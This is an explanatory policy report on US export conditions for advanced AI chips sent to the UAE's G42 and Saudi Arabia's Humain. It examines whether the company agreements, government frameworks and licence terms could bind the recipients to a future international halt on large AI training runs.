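# Security conditions in Gulf AI chip export deals, and whether they could bind recipients to a future training halt

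## What are the Gulf chip deals, and what would a halt clause add to them?

The Gulf chip deals are a series of agreements, beginning in April 2024, under which companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia get advanced American AI chips in return for security promises about who may use the chips and how well the owners guard them. The chips go into large data centres, which state-backed Gulf companies mostly own and American companies often run. If several states one day agreed to stop the largest AI training runs, a halt clause included in the chip deals beforehand could oblige the Gulf recipients to stop too.

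### Why chips matter, and how the United States controls them

Training is the stage in which a developer builds an AI model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. The GB300, the Nvidia chip in most of the Gulf deals, can do roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If 35,000 of them ran for three months at 40% of that speed, they would complete about 3 × 10^26 operations, which would take a single chip more than 8,000 years.

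Whoever controls the supply of chips therefore has some control over who can train the largest models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on goods with both civil and military uses, applied this reasoning in a worldwide chip rule of January 2025. The rule treated large clusters of chips as necessary for training the most advanced models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS never enforced that rule and has since withdrawn it. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, rests on the same premise. That rule is meant to keep companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries from training advanced models on US chips in overseas data centres.

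Congress gave BIS its main powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so American authority over a chip continues after it reaches Abu Dhabi. The United States also controls chips made abroad, including the majority of Nvidia's advanced chips, which are made in Taiwan, through a rule on foreign goods made with American technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), in November BIS kept that rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

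The detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They may require an exporter to get a licence, which is permission from BIS to send particular goods to a particular recipient. BIS can attach requirements, called licence conditions, and anyone who breaks one violates the EAR. A licence exception allows an exporter who meets the terms set out in the regulations to ship without applying for a licence.

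Whether a chip export needs a US licence depends largely on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into lettered groups: A:5 holds close partners, D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise concerns about national security and missile technology, and D:5 holds countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The chip controls began in October 2022 with China as their main target. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to all three D groups, which brought in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Countries outside those groups could generally still get the chips without a licence in July 2026, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains.

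That month BIS moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* stresses that the move did not by itself lift the licence requirement for AI chips. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS still requires licences for AI chips going to the UAE, except those for Emirati government agencies or companies on a new list, Supplement No. 8. Saudi Arabia has no equivalent list.

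### Who owns the data centres and who runs them

G42 is the Abu Dhabi AI company at the centre of the Emirati deals. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes it as effectively controlled by the UAE. G42's subsidiary Khazna builds data centres, and its cloud company, Core42, rents out computing power. MGX, also in Abu Dhabi, is a state-linked AI investor. It is not on the July list, but BIS said it would look favourably on licence applications that involve MGX.

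Humain is Saudi Arabia's younger equivalent of G42. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns the company, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Humain launched in May 2025 and was preparing to sell shares to the public 16 months later, with no timetable or size for the offering, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

The American firms are mostly operators and tenants. Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 in 2024 and runs its Azure cloud inside G42's buildings, under a security agreement between the two companies. The largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. G42 owns the first part of the campus,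 a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. Its partners in the cluster are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, reported that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had its own data-centre project in Saudi Arabia ready to launch in 2026. AWS will also run an "AI Zone" with Humain, a joint investment of more than $5 billion. Elon Musk has announced a 500-megawatt site with Humain for his company xAI, and Hancock (2026) lists it among the kingdom's Nvidia projects in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. In Humain's newest expansion, 50 of the 84 megawatts are for a US customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. But Humain plans to operate its main Nvidia clusters itself, and Saudi officials have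 described them as a national asset for training the country's own models.

Who operates a cluster matters a good deal for a halt. Where AWS or OpenAI runs the machines, Washington can deal with an American company at home. Where G42 or Humain runs them, a company that answers to a Gulf government decides whether to start or stop a training run, so a halt would depend more on the recipient's promise. Chavez reports that in the UAE, 100,000 chips a year are expected to go to G42's own systems and 400,000 to American firms. In either case, Gulf parties control the land, buildings and power supply.

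### Planned, authorised and delivered chips

The largest numbers in news about these deals are for planned exports, and the exports permitted later were smaller. The first licences under the May 2025 agreement with the UAE covered only American operators and excluded G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. G42 and Humain received theirs in November 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says that both companies may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which probably means 35,000 each.

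There is less evidence that chips have been delivered. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced that a first batch had arrived, but did not give the number of chips (Combs, 2026, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*). In August *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (TradeArabia, 2026) carried the companies' announcement that systems with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, were serving Humain's customers. The latest news, from December, is that the first two buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus are complete (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). Of the companies involved, Microsoft has been the most open about quantities.

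| Date | Event | Stage | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft announces $1.5 billion investment in G42 | Planned | No figure | Chavez |
| September 2024 | US approves chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE | Authorised | No figure | Chavez |
| May 2025 | US–UAE agreement and 5-gigawatt campus | Planned | Reportedly up to 500,000 a year | Chavez |
| May 2025 | Nvidia–Humain partnership | Planned | 18,000 GB300s at first, hundreds of thousands over five years | Chavez |
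| September 2025 | New licences for Microsoft in the UAE | Authorised | GB300s equal to 60,400 A100s | Microsoft |
| October 2025 | First licences under the May agreement, for US operators only | Authorised | No figure | Tom's Hardware |
| November 2025 | Microsoft reports its existing stock in the UAE | Delivered | Equal to 21,500 A100s | Microsoft |
| November 2025 | Approvals for G42 and Humain | Authorised | Equal to up to 35,000 GB300s each | Commerce Department |
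| November 2025 | Humain states its purchase plans | Planned | 600,000 Nvidia chips | Hancock |
| May 2026 | First batch under the new deals reaches the UAE | Delivered | No figure | Combs |
| July 2026 | Licence-free access for UAE agencies, G42, Core42 and eight US firms | Authorised | No ceiling | Federal Register |
| August 2026 | AMD systems go live for Humain | Delivered | No figure | TradeArabia |
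| October 2026 | Humain and Nvidia announce expansion | Planned | About 27,000 | Hancock |
| December 2026 | First two campus buildings complete, for 200 megawatts | Built | No figure | Nagraj |

The rows cannot be summed, because the same chips can appear in both a plan and the licence for it, and because Microsoft reports its chips as equivalents of the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020 that is several times weaker than a GB300. Microsoft's 21,500 is the only delivered quantity in the table.

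Electrical power provides a rough check on the chip counts. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the campus's first 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 chips, and the 35,000 that Commerce approved for G42 in 2025 would use about a third of the supply. Humain's October plan allows about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, and at that rate the same 200 megawatts would power about 64,000. Chavez gives a figure of 100,000 chips for the whole 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster, which looks three to five times too low at these rates.

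Construction has met the Stargate partners' target of 200 megawatts in 2026 but is well short of the 500 promised in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Most of the chips planned for each country probably haven't shipped yet, and a supplier can more easily ask for a new term before delivery than after.

### What a halt clause would add

A training halt is a stop, agreed by several states, to AI training runs above a set size, probably measured in FLOP. Smaller runs could continue, and so could the everyday use of finished models, which occupies many of the same chips. States have not agreed to such a halt. A halt clause is a term in an export deal that obliges the recipient to comply with a training halt if states later agree to one. The recipient would accept this duty along with the chips, perhaps years before anyone knew whether it would apply.

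This makes it an unusual promise, as the existing terms show. Some of them impose a fixed duty that both sides understand when they sign, such as G42's undertaking to keep Chinese entities out of its customer base. It may be hard to establish whether G42 honours that undertaking, but there is little doubt about what it requires.

Other terms impose a moving duty, one tied to a law or list that somebody else can change. In their 2024 agreement, Microsoft and G42 committed to comply with US export control law. Outside that agreement, G42 also chose to check its business partners against the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's list of parties under trade restrictions. When the US government adds a name, G42 has more to check, with no new negotiation. The law can also expand. On 19 November 2026 it began to require licences for data centres that supply large amounts of computing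 power to companies headquartered in China, even where the chips had arrived earlier for another use. A company that had promised in 2024 to obey US export law then had to meet this requirement as well.

A halt clause would create a duty that begins only if governments later agree to a halt, which may never happen. US export law, by contrast, already exists when a recipient promises to follow it, and one government writes it. Several governments would write a halt agreement, possibly including China and possibly without the UAE or Saudi Arabia. They would set the size limit, starting date and length of the halt long after the recipient had signed.

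The clause would also restrain a different kind of conduct from the published terms, which mainly keep chips, and remote access to them, away from outsiders. The 2025 campus announcement refers to checks on customers and to preventing diversion, which means passing chips or access to a party that the exporter's government has not approved. Commerce made its approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop customers from getting around the limits on physical shipments. A halt clause would instead require an approved owner, with properly guarded chips and acceptable customers, to stop doing something that had been lawful until then.

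No published term of any Gulf deal mentions a training halt. The companies have not released the text of the Microsoft–G42 agreement, so it could contain a relevant term, though nothing in public accounts suggests it does. The halt clause is a proposal, but it could build on other monitoring requirements. Chavez expected the licences for both countries to require activity logs, audits and inspection rights for the United States. These measures are meant to catch diverted chips and hidden customers, but inspectors checking whether a large training run had stopped would ask for many of the same records.

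## What have the companies and the Gulf governments promised?

Microsoft and G42 made the first security promises in April 2024, and governments began adding their own a year later. The company agreement is the most specific and the only one with a publicly known penalty, but it seems to cover only systems Microsoft runs. The promises between governments cover whole countries but are much vaguer.

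### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

Microsoft announced the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA) together with its investment in G42. Microsoft described it as an agreement between the two companies, "developed in close consultation with both the UAE and U.S. governments". No government is a party to it, despite the name.

Most of the public detail on the terms comes from Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, a Reuters report from May 2024. Under the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA), each company gives security assurances to its own government, G42 to the UAE and Microsoft to the United States. Washington and Abu Dhabi had no direct agreement on sensitive technology at the time. On this account, the US government had no promise from G42 that it could invoke under the IGAA. If G42 broke its assurances, Washington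 would have had to act through Microsoft or the UAE, or use its separate power over export licences.

G42 must follow a "know your customer" rule, which requires it to establish who is using Microsoft's technology. Accounts differ slightly on what it must then prohibit. Chavez describes a duty to exclude Chinese entities, while Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 would not allow Chinese firms to use the technology to train AI models. If the agreement does contain a ban on training, G42 has already accepted a limit on what customers may do, as a halt clause would require, though only for one group of customers. To enforce such a ban, G42 would also need some way to tell when a customer is training a model.

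The agreement is also meant to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that a second phase of the deal might send weights to the UAE, with no firm timetable. Developers could not encrypt weights while a model was running, and Smith thought promising methods were at least a year away. Microsoft therefore considered a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre for the chips and weights, with restricted access. Chavez adds that the design would also isolate them with software barriers between systems. Both accounts describe the vault as an option Microsoft considered, and neither confirms that the IGAA requires it.

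A joint compliance committee of the two companies checks all this. According to Chavez, it should meet every quarter to review how the companies are carrying out the agreement and what risks have come up. Chavez doesn't mention a seat on the committee for either government. Quarterly meetings may be enough for reviewing customer lists, but a three-month training run could begin and end between two of them.

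Any transfer also needed the Commerce Department's approval. Smith called the provisions for this "informal" and said one could tell quite clearly whether the Secretary of Commerce approved of something.

If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Arbitration is a private alternative to court, and most countries have agreed under a 1958 convention to enforce foreign arbitration awards. Microsoft would not have to rely on the UAE's courts, and it told Reuters that it could seize assets in many countries.

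This is a serious commercial penalty, but it would be a poor way to stop a training run. Arbitration often takes more than a year, and a fine would not undo the training. Only Microsoft could bring the case, and it would be claiming damages from a company that it partly owns and whose board includes Smith.

The agreement's coverage is a bigger limitation. Chavez concludes that the IGAA appears to apply only to the Azure cloud systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centres. It seems to exclude G42's projects with other companies' technology, and some that use Microsoft's technology but that Microsoft does not operate. The agreement therefore probably doesn't cover the clusters that G42 runs itself, where a halt would depend most on G42's promise. Those clusters could grow quickly now that G42 and Core42 have licence-free access to AI chips, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes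 it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

Some of G42's best-known steps to reassure Washington were not part of the IGAA. The company removed equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Chavez treats these steps, along with G42's screening of business partners against the US list of restricted parties, as the company's own policy decisions, and thinks G42 made them partly in anticipation of the agreement. According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, another Reuters report, G42 began removing Chinese hardware and selling its Chinese investments under US pressure.

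Because these steps were voluntary, G42 could presumably reverse them without owing Microsoft a penalty. They also had no effect on the rest of the UAE, where Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business still had a presence in May 2025. A source had told Reuters that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE. Still, G42 made expensive changes when its access to American technology depended on them, which is some evidence of how it might respond to pressure for a halt.

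The secrecy of the terms drew a complaint in Congress. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Reuters that Congress had still not received a comprehensive briefing on the agreement, despite its implications for national security. He worried that the safeguards would not protect American technology from Chinese espionage. Microsoft's executives replied in general terms that the agreement had safeguards. Secrecy would also be a problem for a training halt, because the other states in a halt agreement could not read the contract of the UAE's largest AI company to check whether it had to comply.

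### Would the IGAA cover a halt that came later?

In Microsoft's announcement, both companies committed to comply with US and international laws and regulations on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The commitment includes no date, so it could refer to the law in force at signing or the law in force whenever the companies act. It could cover a future training halt only under the second reading.

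The evidence favours the second reading, at least for American law. Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 must comply with US regulations as they evolve. Everyone involved had reason to expect new rules. No US regulation restricted the export of AI models in May 2024, but McCaul and other lawmakers had just advanced a bill to give officials more explicit power over such exports. Regulators had proposed but not yet enacted a know-your-customer rule, so the IGAA went further than the law required on that point. A Commerce Department spokesperson said that export controls would govern any transfers under the deal, including "potential future controls". Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, accepted that the company would have to follow export control regulations, and did not limit this to those then in force.

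If the Commerce Department wrote a training halt into its export regulations, and the rule could lawfully reach G42 in Abu Dhabi, G42 would probably owe compliance to Microsoft as well as to the US government on the systems that the IGAA covers. The IGAA's wording includes laws on trade, security or responsible AI, and a halt rule could easily count as one.

A halt treaty would be a harder case. The remark about evolving rules concerned US regulations, and nobody is on record saying the same of international ones. Treaties also mostly bind the states that join them. A company is usually bound only when its own government, or another with authority over it, passes a law to implement the treaty. If the UAE joined a halt treaty and passed such a law, G42 would have to obey it with or without the IGAA. If the UAE stayed out, G42 could reasonably argue that the treaty was not a law that applied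 to it.

Governments might also announce a halt in a joint declaration without legal force, which is how they have made many of their international commitments on AI. G42 could choose to follow such a declaration, but the published wording would not cover it, because the declaration would not be a law or regulation.

All of this is based on one sentence in a press release. The contract itself may define the relevant laws more narrowly. Long-term commercial contracts also often allow a party to renegotiate or leave when a change in the law makes its obligations much more expensive. The two companies could presumably amend the agreement themselves, since no government is a party to it.

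### The US–UAE framework of May 2025

The US and UAE governments made their first known set of promises to each other on 15 May 2025, when they agreed on the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. No full text appears to be public. The terms come from statements by the White House, the US Commerce Department and the UAE's foreign ministry, each of which lists different commitments.

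In the White House's version, which KSL quotes, the UAE commits to "further align their national security regulations with the United States", with strong protections against the diversion of American technology. This term matters most for a training halt. Because it concerns the law that the UAE will apply on its own territory, it could extend to clusters that G42 operates itself, to other Emirati companies and even to chips from non-US suppliers, none of which the IGAA seems to cover.

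The promise could also come to cover new American rules. If Washington adopted a training halt as a national security regulation, it could cite this commitment when asking the UAE for a matching rule. But "further align" does not specify how closely the rules must match, and the White House did not set a date or list the regulations involved, singling out only the prevention of diversion. The UAE could reply that it had agreed to bring its rules closer to American ones in general, not to copy each new one.

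The UAE could also point to its own account of the deal. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) refers to "a set of joint commitments" for protecting critical technologies, and to a first data centre that will meet "robust US security standards", but does not mention aligning regulations. Setting a standard for one data centre is much narrower than aligning a country's regulations. In a dispute over a halt, each government would have its own official summary to cite.

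The Commerce Department said that the two countries would work together to improve know-your-customer checks for the new Abu Dhabi campus. The IGAA requires G42 to do the checking itself, whereas the framework gives the governments a shared task, and it would be harder to show that either one had failed. The department did not say who approves the cloud providers that may use the campus alongside the large American ones. If Washington has a say, it could perhaps keep out a provider that refused to observe a halt.

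The investment commitment is the easiest to measure. The UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States that are at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi goes ahead in full, the UAE would have to support at least 5 gigawatts of data centres in the United States. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) similarly described Stargate UAE as the partnership's first project, with "dual investments".

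Matching investment would put a large part of the UAE's AI spending in the United States, where the US government could enforce a halt without asking Abu Dhabi. It would not restrict what anyone does with a data centre. Chavez warns that American AI companies that rely on Gulf money may give more weight to Emirati and Saudi priorities.

The United States also agreed to facilitate deeper technology cooperation, including the first 1-gigawatt data centre, and the two governments agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department mentioned giving the UAE more chips, so the public statements contain no explicit exchange of chips for good conduct. This matters for a halt clause because the simplest response to a breach is to stop supplying chips, and a supplier can do that with less dispute if the deal makes supply conditional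 on good conduct.

The governments agreed to set up a working group within 30 days, by mid-June 2025, to implement the framework's commitments and to monitor and assess progress. The foreign ministry's summary mentions no power to inspect data centres and no procedure for handling a breach. In October 2025, Chavez still considered the detailed security conditions and the means of enforcing them unresolved, and found that Stargate UAE had no agreement equivalent to the IGAA. Unlike the IGAA's committee, the working group has only governments as members, so the two countries could negotiate a duty to halt there without the companies' consent.

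### The US–Saudi partnership of November 2025

Saudi Arabia had no such framework when Chavez examined the Gulf deals in October 2025, and Humain had not announced a company agreement like the IGAA with Amazon's cloud business or Nvidia. Chavez attributes the difference to the IGAA having come out of a period of intense work by US agencies and scrutiny by Congress, while US officials took a lighter approach to the Humain deals.

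A month later, on 19 November 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which they announced in a *Joint Statement* (2025). The agreement closed the gap between the governments, at least formally. Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Saudi Arabia announced strategic Artificial Intelligence partnership* classifies it as a government-to-government framework.

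The State Department was more open about chips in describing the Saudi partnership than the White House had been in the UAE's case. MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025) quotes the department's description, which lists the supply of advanced semiconductors first, followed by AI applications, infrastructure, national capabilities and investment. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) adds that the partners want to use the kingdom's land, energy and location to build groups of AI facilities that serve local, regional and global demand. Because the partnership explicitly covers chip supply, US officials could fairly argue that it should also cover a later rule on how Saudi Arabia uses the chips.

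The security terms are much less detailed. The main wording, in Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*, is that the two countries will pursue an economic security partnership "to deepen shared security commitments". Public descriptions of the deal do not explain what these commitments are. They include no equivalent of the UAE's promises to align its regulations and check customers, and they mention no body to monitor compliance and no penalty for breaches.

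A House Republican Policy Committee paper refers to safeguards that protect American technology. It mentions them alongside the Commerce Department's approval of up to 70,000 chips for two Gulf companies, which fits the reading of 35,000 each for G42 and Humain. The paper also covers the US-Saudi Strategic Defense Agreement, which affirms the United States as Saudi Arabia's primary partner. The AI partnership is therefore part of a wider relationship in which Saudi Arabia has a good deal to lose. That could make its government reluctant to defy the United States over a training halt, but it creates no written obligation to comply.

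### Pax Silica and a contrast from Paris

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries, including the UAE, plus the European Union and Taiwan as members after a summit in June 2026. Bean thinks the group is well placed to achieve its purpose, but reports that critics find it unfocused, too centred on the United States and not binding.

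The founding text supports the last criticism. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members "believe", "encourage", "recognize" and "seek". On security, they "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technology from undue access, influence or control. A commitment worded this loosely would be hard to breach. The firmest wording is on supply, where members will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration provides for no inspections or penalties.

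A second text, from the June summit, would if anything count against a halt. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The UAE was among roughly 35 signatories, according to Gulf News' *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026), and its delegation included G42, Core42 and MGX. A ban on the largest training runs would be among the strictest forms of AI regulation. The June text probably could not prevent the UAE from accepting such a ban, but an Emirati negotiator who wanted to refuse could cite it as a policy that Washington had promoted.

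The newest text is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the signatories as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. Saudi Arabia did not sign. The declaration defines what the countries want to protect more fully than the founding text does. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software and knowledge that could cause serious harm if hostile actors stole or otherwise acquired them, and "critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks and digital systems.

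These definitions cover only protection from outsiders. If G42 trained a very large model on its own chips, in a well-guarded building and for an approved customer, that would involve no theft, diversion or disruption. The signatories also proposed five working groups. One, on security and resilience, could in principle discuss a training halt. Another is on pro-innovation policy.

Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the San Francisco Declaration as political cooperation without a treaty's legal obligations, and says any specific measures will probably depend on later decisions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the signatories did not specify how they will carry out their commitments.

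Six days earlier, a different group of governments and companies had signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which comes much closer to addressing a halt. In it, developers of the most advanced models commit to having "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop any model operations they control, even in the middle of training. They also pledge to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. The compliance pledge has no cut-off date, so it would already cover a training halt if a national authority made one part of its standards.

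Microsoft and OpenAI, which are both involved in data centres in the UAE, signed the Paris Declaration. Their commitment presumably applies there wherever they control the model's operations. G42, Humain, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and the United States are not on the list of signatories. Bahrain is, which shows that a Gulf monarchy can endorse such language, although Bahrain has far less AI computing at stake than its neighbours. Like the Pax Silica texts, the declaration has no stated penalty. Installing a shutdown mechanism also does not commit a company to using it whenever governments ask.

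### Who has promised what to whom

| Instrument | Who promised whom | Full text public? | Main promise | Who checks | Known penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGAA, April 2024 | G42 and Microsoft promised each other, and each its home government | No | Screen customers, obey US and international law, protect technology | Joint committee of the two companies | Financial penalties, through London arbitration | Chavez; Free Malaysia Today |
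| US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, May 2025 | The two governments promised each other | Apparently not; official summaries only | Align regulations, prevent diversion, improve customer checks, match investment | Working group of the two governments | None | Commerce Department; KSL; UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership, November 2025 | The two governments promised each other | Joint statement only | Deepen "shared security commitments" | Nobody named | None | Al Riyadh Daily |
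| Pax Silica Declaration, the founding text | Members promised one another; the UAE has joined | Yes | Cooperate on protecting sensitive technology | Nobody named | None | *Pax Silica Declaration* |
| Pax Silica AI statement, June 2026 | About 35 signatories, including the UAE | Yes | Prefer pro-growth policies to strict AI regulation | Nobody named | None | MLex; Gulf News |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten governments, including the UAE, promised one another | Yes | Protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure | Nobody named; five working groups proposed | None | Times of Oman |
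| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies; no Emirati or Saudi party | Yes | Build shutdown mechanisms, follow national safety standards | National authorities and independent evaluators | None | Government.nl |

In export deals, a government-to-government assurance is a promise by the recipient's government to the US government about how it will protect or use the exported technology. Only the US–UAE framework clearly contains one. Whatever the framework's legal force, the UAE told Washington that it would prevent diversion, control access to the technology and bring its regulations closer to American ones.

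The US–Saudi partnership probably also contains an assurance, since the two ministers referred to security commitments, but it is hard to tell what Riyadh has assured Washington of without knowing the content. The Pax Silica texts are agreements between governments, but they are too general to count as promises about particular exports. In the IGAA, a company makes specific promises about exported technology.

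The published promises are weakest for the clusters that Gulf companies run for themselves. G42's clusters are covered only by the UAE's general commitments under the 2025 framework, and Humain's only by the unexplained "shared security commitments" in the Saudi partnership. Any more specific duties would have to come from the terms of the Commerce Department's export approvals.

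## What conditions come with permission to export the chips?

The US Commerce Department has attached security conditions to its Gulf chip licences since at least 2024, but it has published very few of them. In July 2026 it stopped requiring licences for the main buyers in the UAE, which probably also freed them from most of the older conditions. Saudi Arabia's Humain still needs licences, so on paper the United States now has more control over Humain's chips than over those of the UAE's G42.

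An American chipmaker's export licence can also create duties for other parties, such as a data-centre owner in Abu Dhabi. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on licensing, the exporter is responsible for all the terms of a licence except those directed at someone else. The exporter must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them, and some licences also require it to get their written acknowledgement. Each licence sets a maximum quantity and dollar value, and most last four years.

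The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review an application before BIS decides. BIS can also require the recipient's government to give an assurance that the goods will have a suitable use before it approves the application. Washington could therefore ask Abu Dhabi or Riyadh for a promise about training under the ordinary procedure.

### Microsoft's licences

The fullest public account of a Gulf licence is Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the deal. The licence, approved in September 2024, was for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE. Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5) and anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. The ban covered people physically in China, the Chinese government, and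 staff of any organisation headquartered in China. One source said it also covered people under US Treasury sanctions.

The licence also prohibited using the site or its chips to train models for people from D:5 countries. Of the published details of Gulf licences, this is the closest to a halt clause. The IGAA may contain a similar limit, but the US government imposed this one. Microsoft had to know which customers were training models, but not the size of their training runs, which a halt would depend on.

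Microsoft has disclosed the number of chips covered by its September 2025 licences but not the conditions. American worries about Chinese access persisted, so the 2024 limits may well have carried over.

### The approvals for G42 and Humain

The Commerce Department approved the sales to G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the limit of 35,000 chips applied to each company separately. The department wrote in its announcement that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about the security and reporting requirements and would monitor compliance. This wording suggests that the department announced the approvals before settling all the terms.

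The department has not published the requirements. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, has urged it to do so, arguing that chipmakers and data-centre operators need clear standards before they invest at scale. The institute wants those standards to cover building security, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries.

Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips and computers, has licences to export three generations of its systems to G42 and to MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. In its May 2026 share prospectus, Cerebras told investors that the licences require the company and its customers to accept "rigorous security and compliance obligations to prevent diversion and abuse of our technology". Meeting these obligations will require more spending on processes, technology and staff. If Cerebras or a customer breaks the conditions, BIS may revoke the licence,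 even after Cerebras has built the machines. Cerebras could also face fines, criminal penalties or the loss of its right to export.

The Cerebras prospectus shows that G42 has had duties of its own under an American supplier's licence. It isn't evidence that BIS often revokes licences, because prospectuses routinely list worst cases. Cerebras doesn't explain "abuse", which could cover what an approved customer does with the machines as well as diversion.

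Licence conditions matter more as training moves to the Gulf. In 2024, according to Axios, G42 was training its models, including the Arabic-English model Jais, in American data centres through its partnership with Cerebras, and the US government could regulate those sites directly.

Cerebras also told investors about a rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 and had still not finalised. It would require American cloud providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. These reports would give the government advance notice of some of the training runs that a halt would forbid. But the rule would apply to American providers and firms that resell their services, so it probably wouldn't cover clusters that G42 runs for itself.

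### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 uses a system called the Regulated Technology Environment to meet American requirements. When Commerce approved chip exports to G42 in November 2025, the company announced that this system would govern the chips' deployment (AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*). Dubai Eye's *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports* quotes G42 describing the system as "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines.

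Commerce's announcement does not mention the system. But the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that certain UAE companies developed compliance frameworks to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion under earlier approvals. G42's description is therefore probably a fair guide to the kind of conditions it accepted, though not their actual text.

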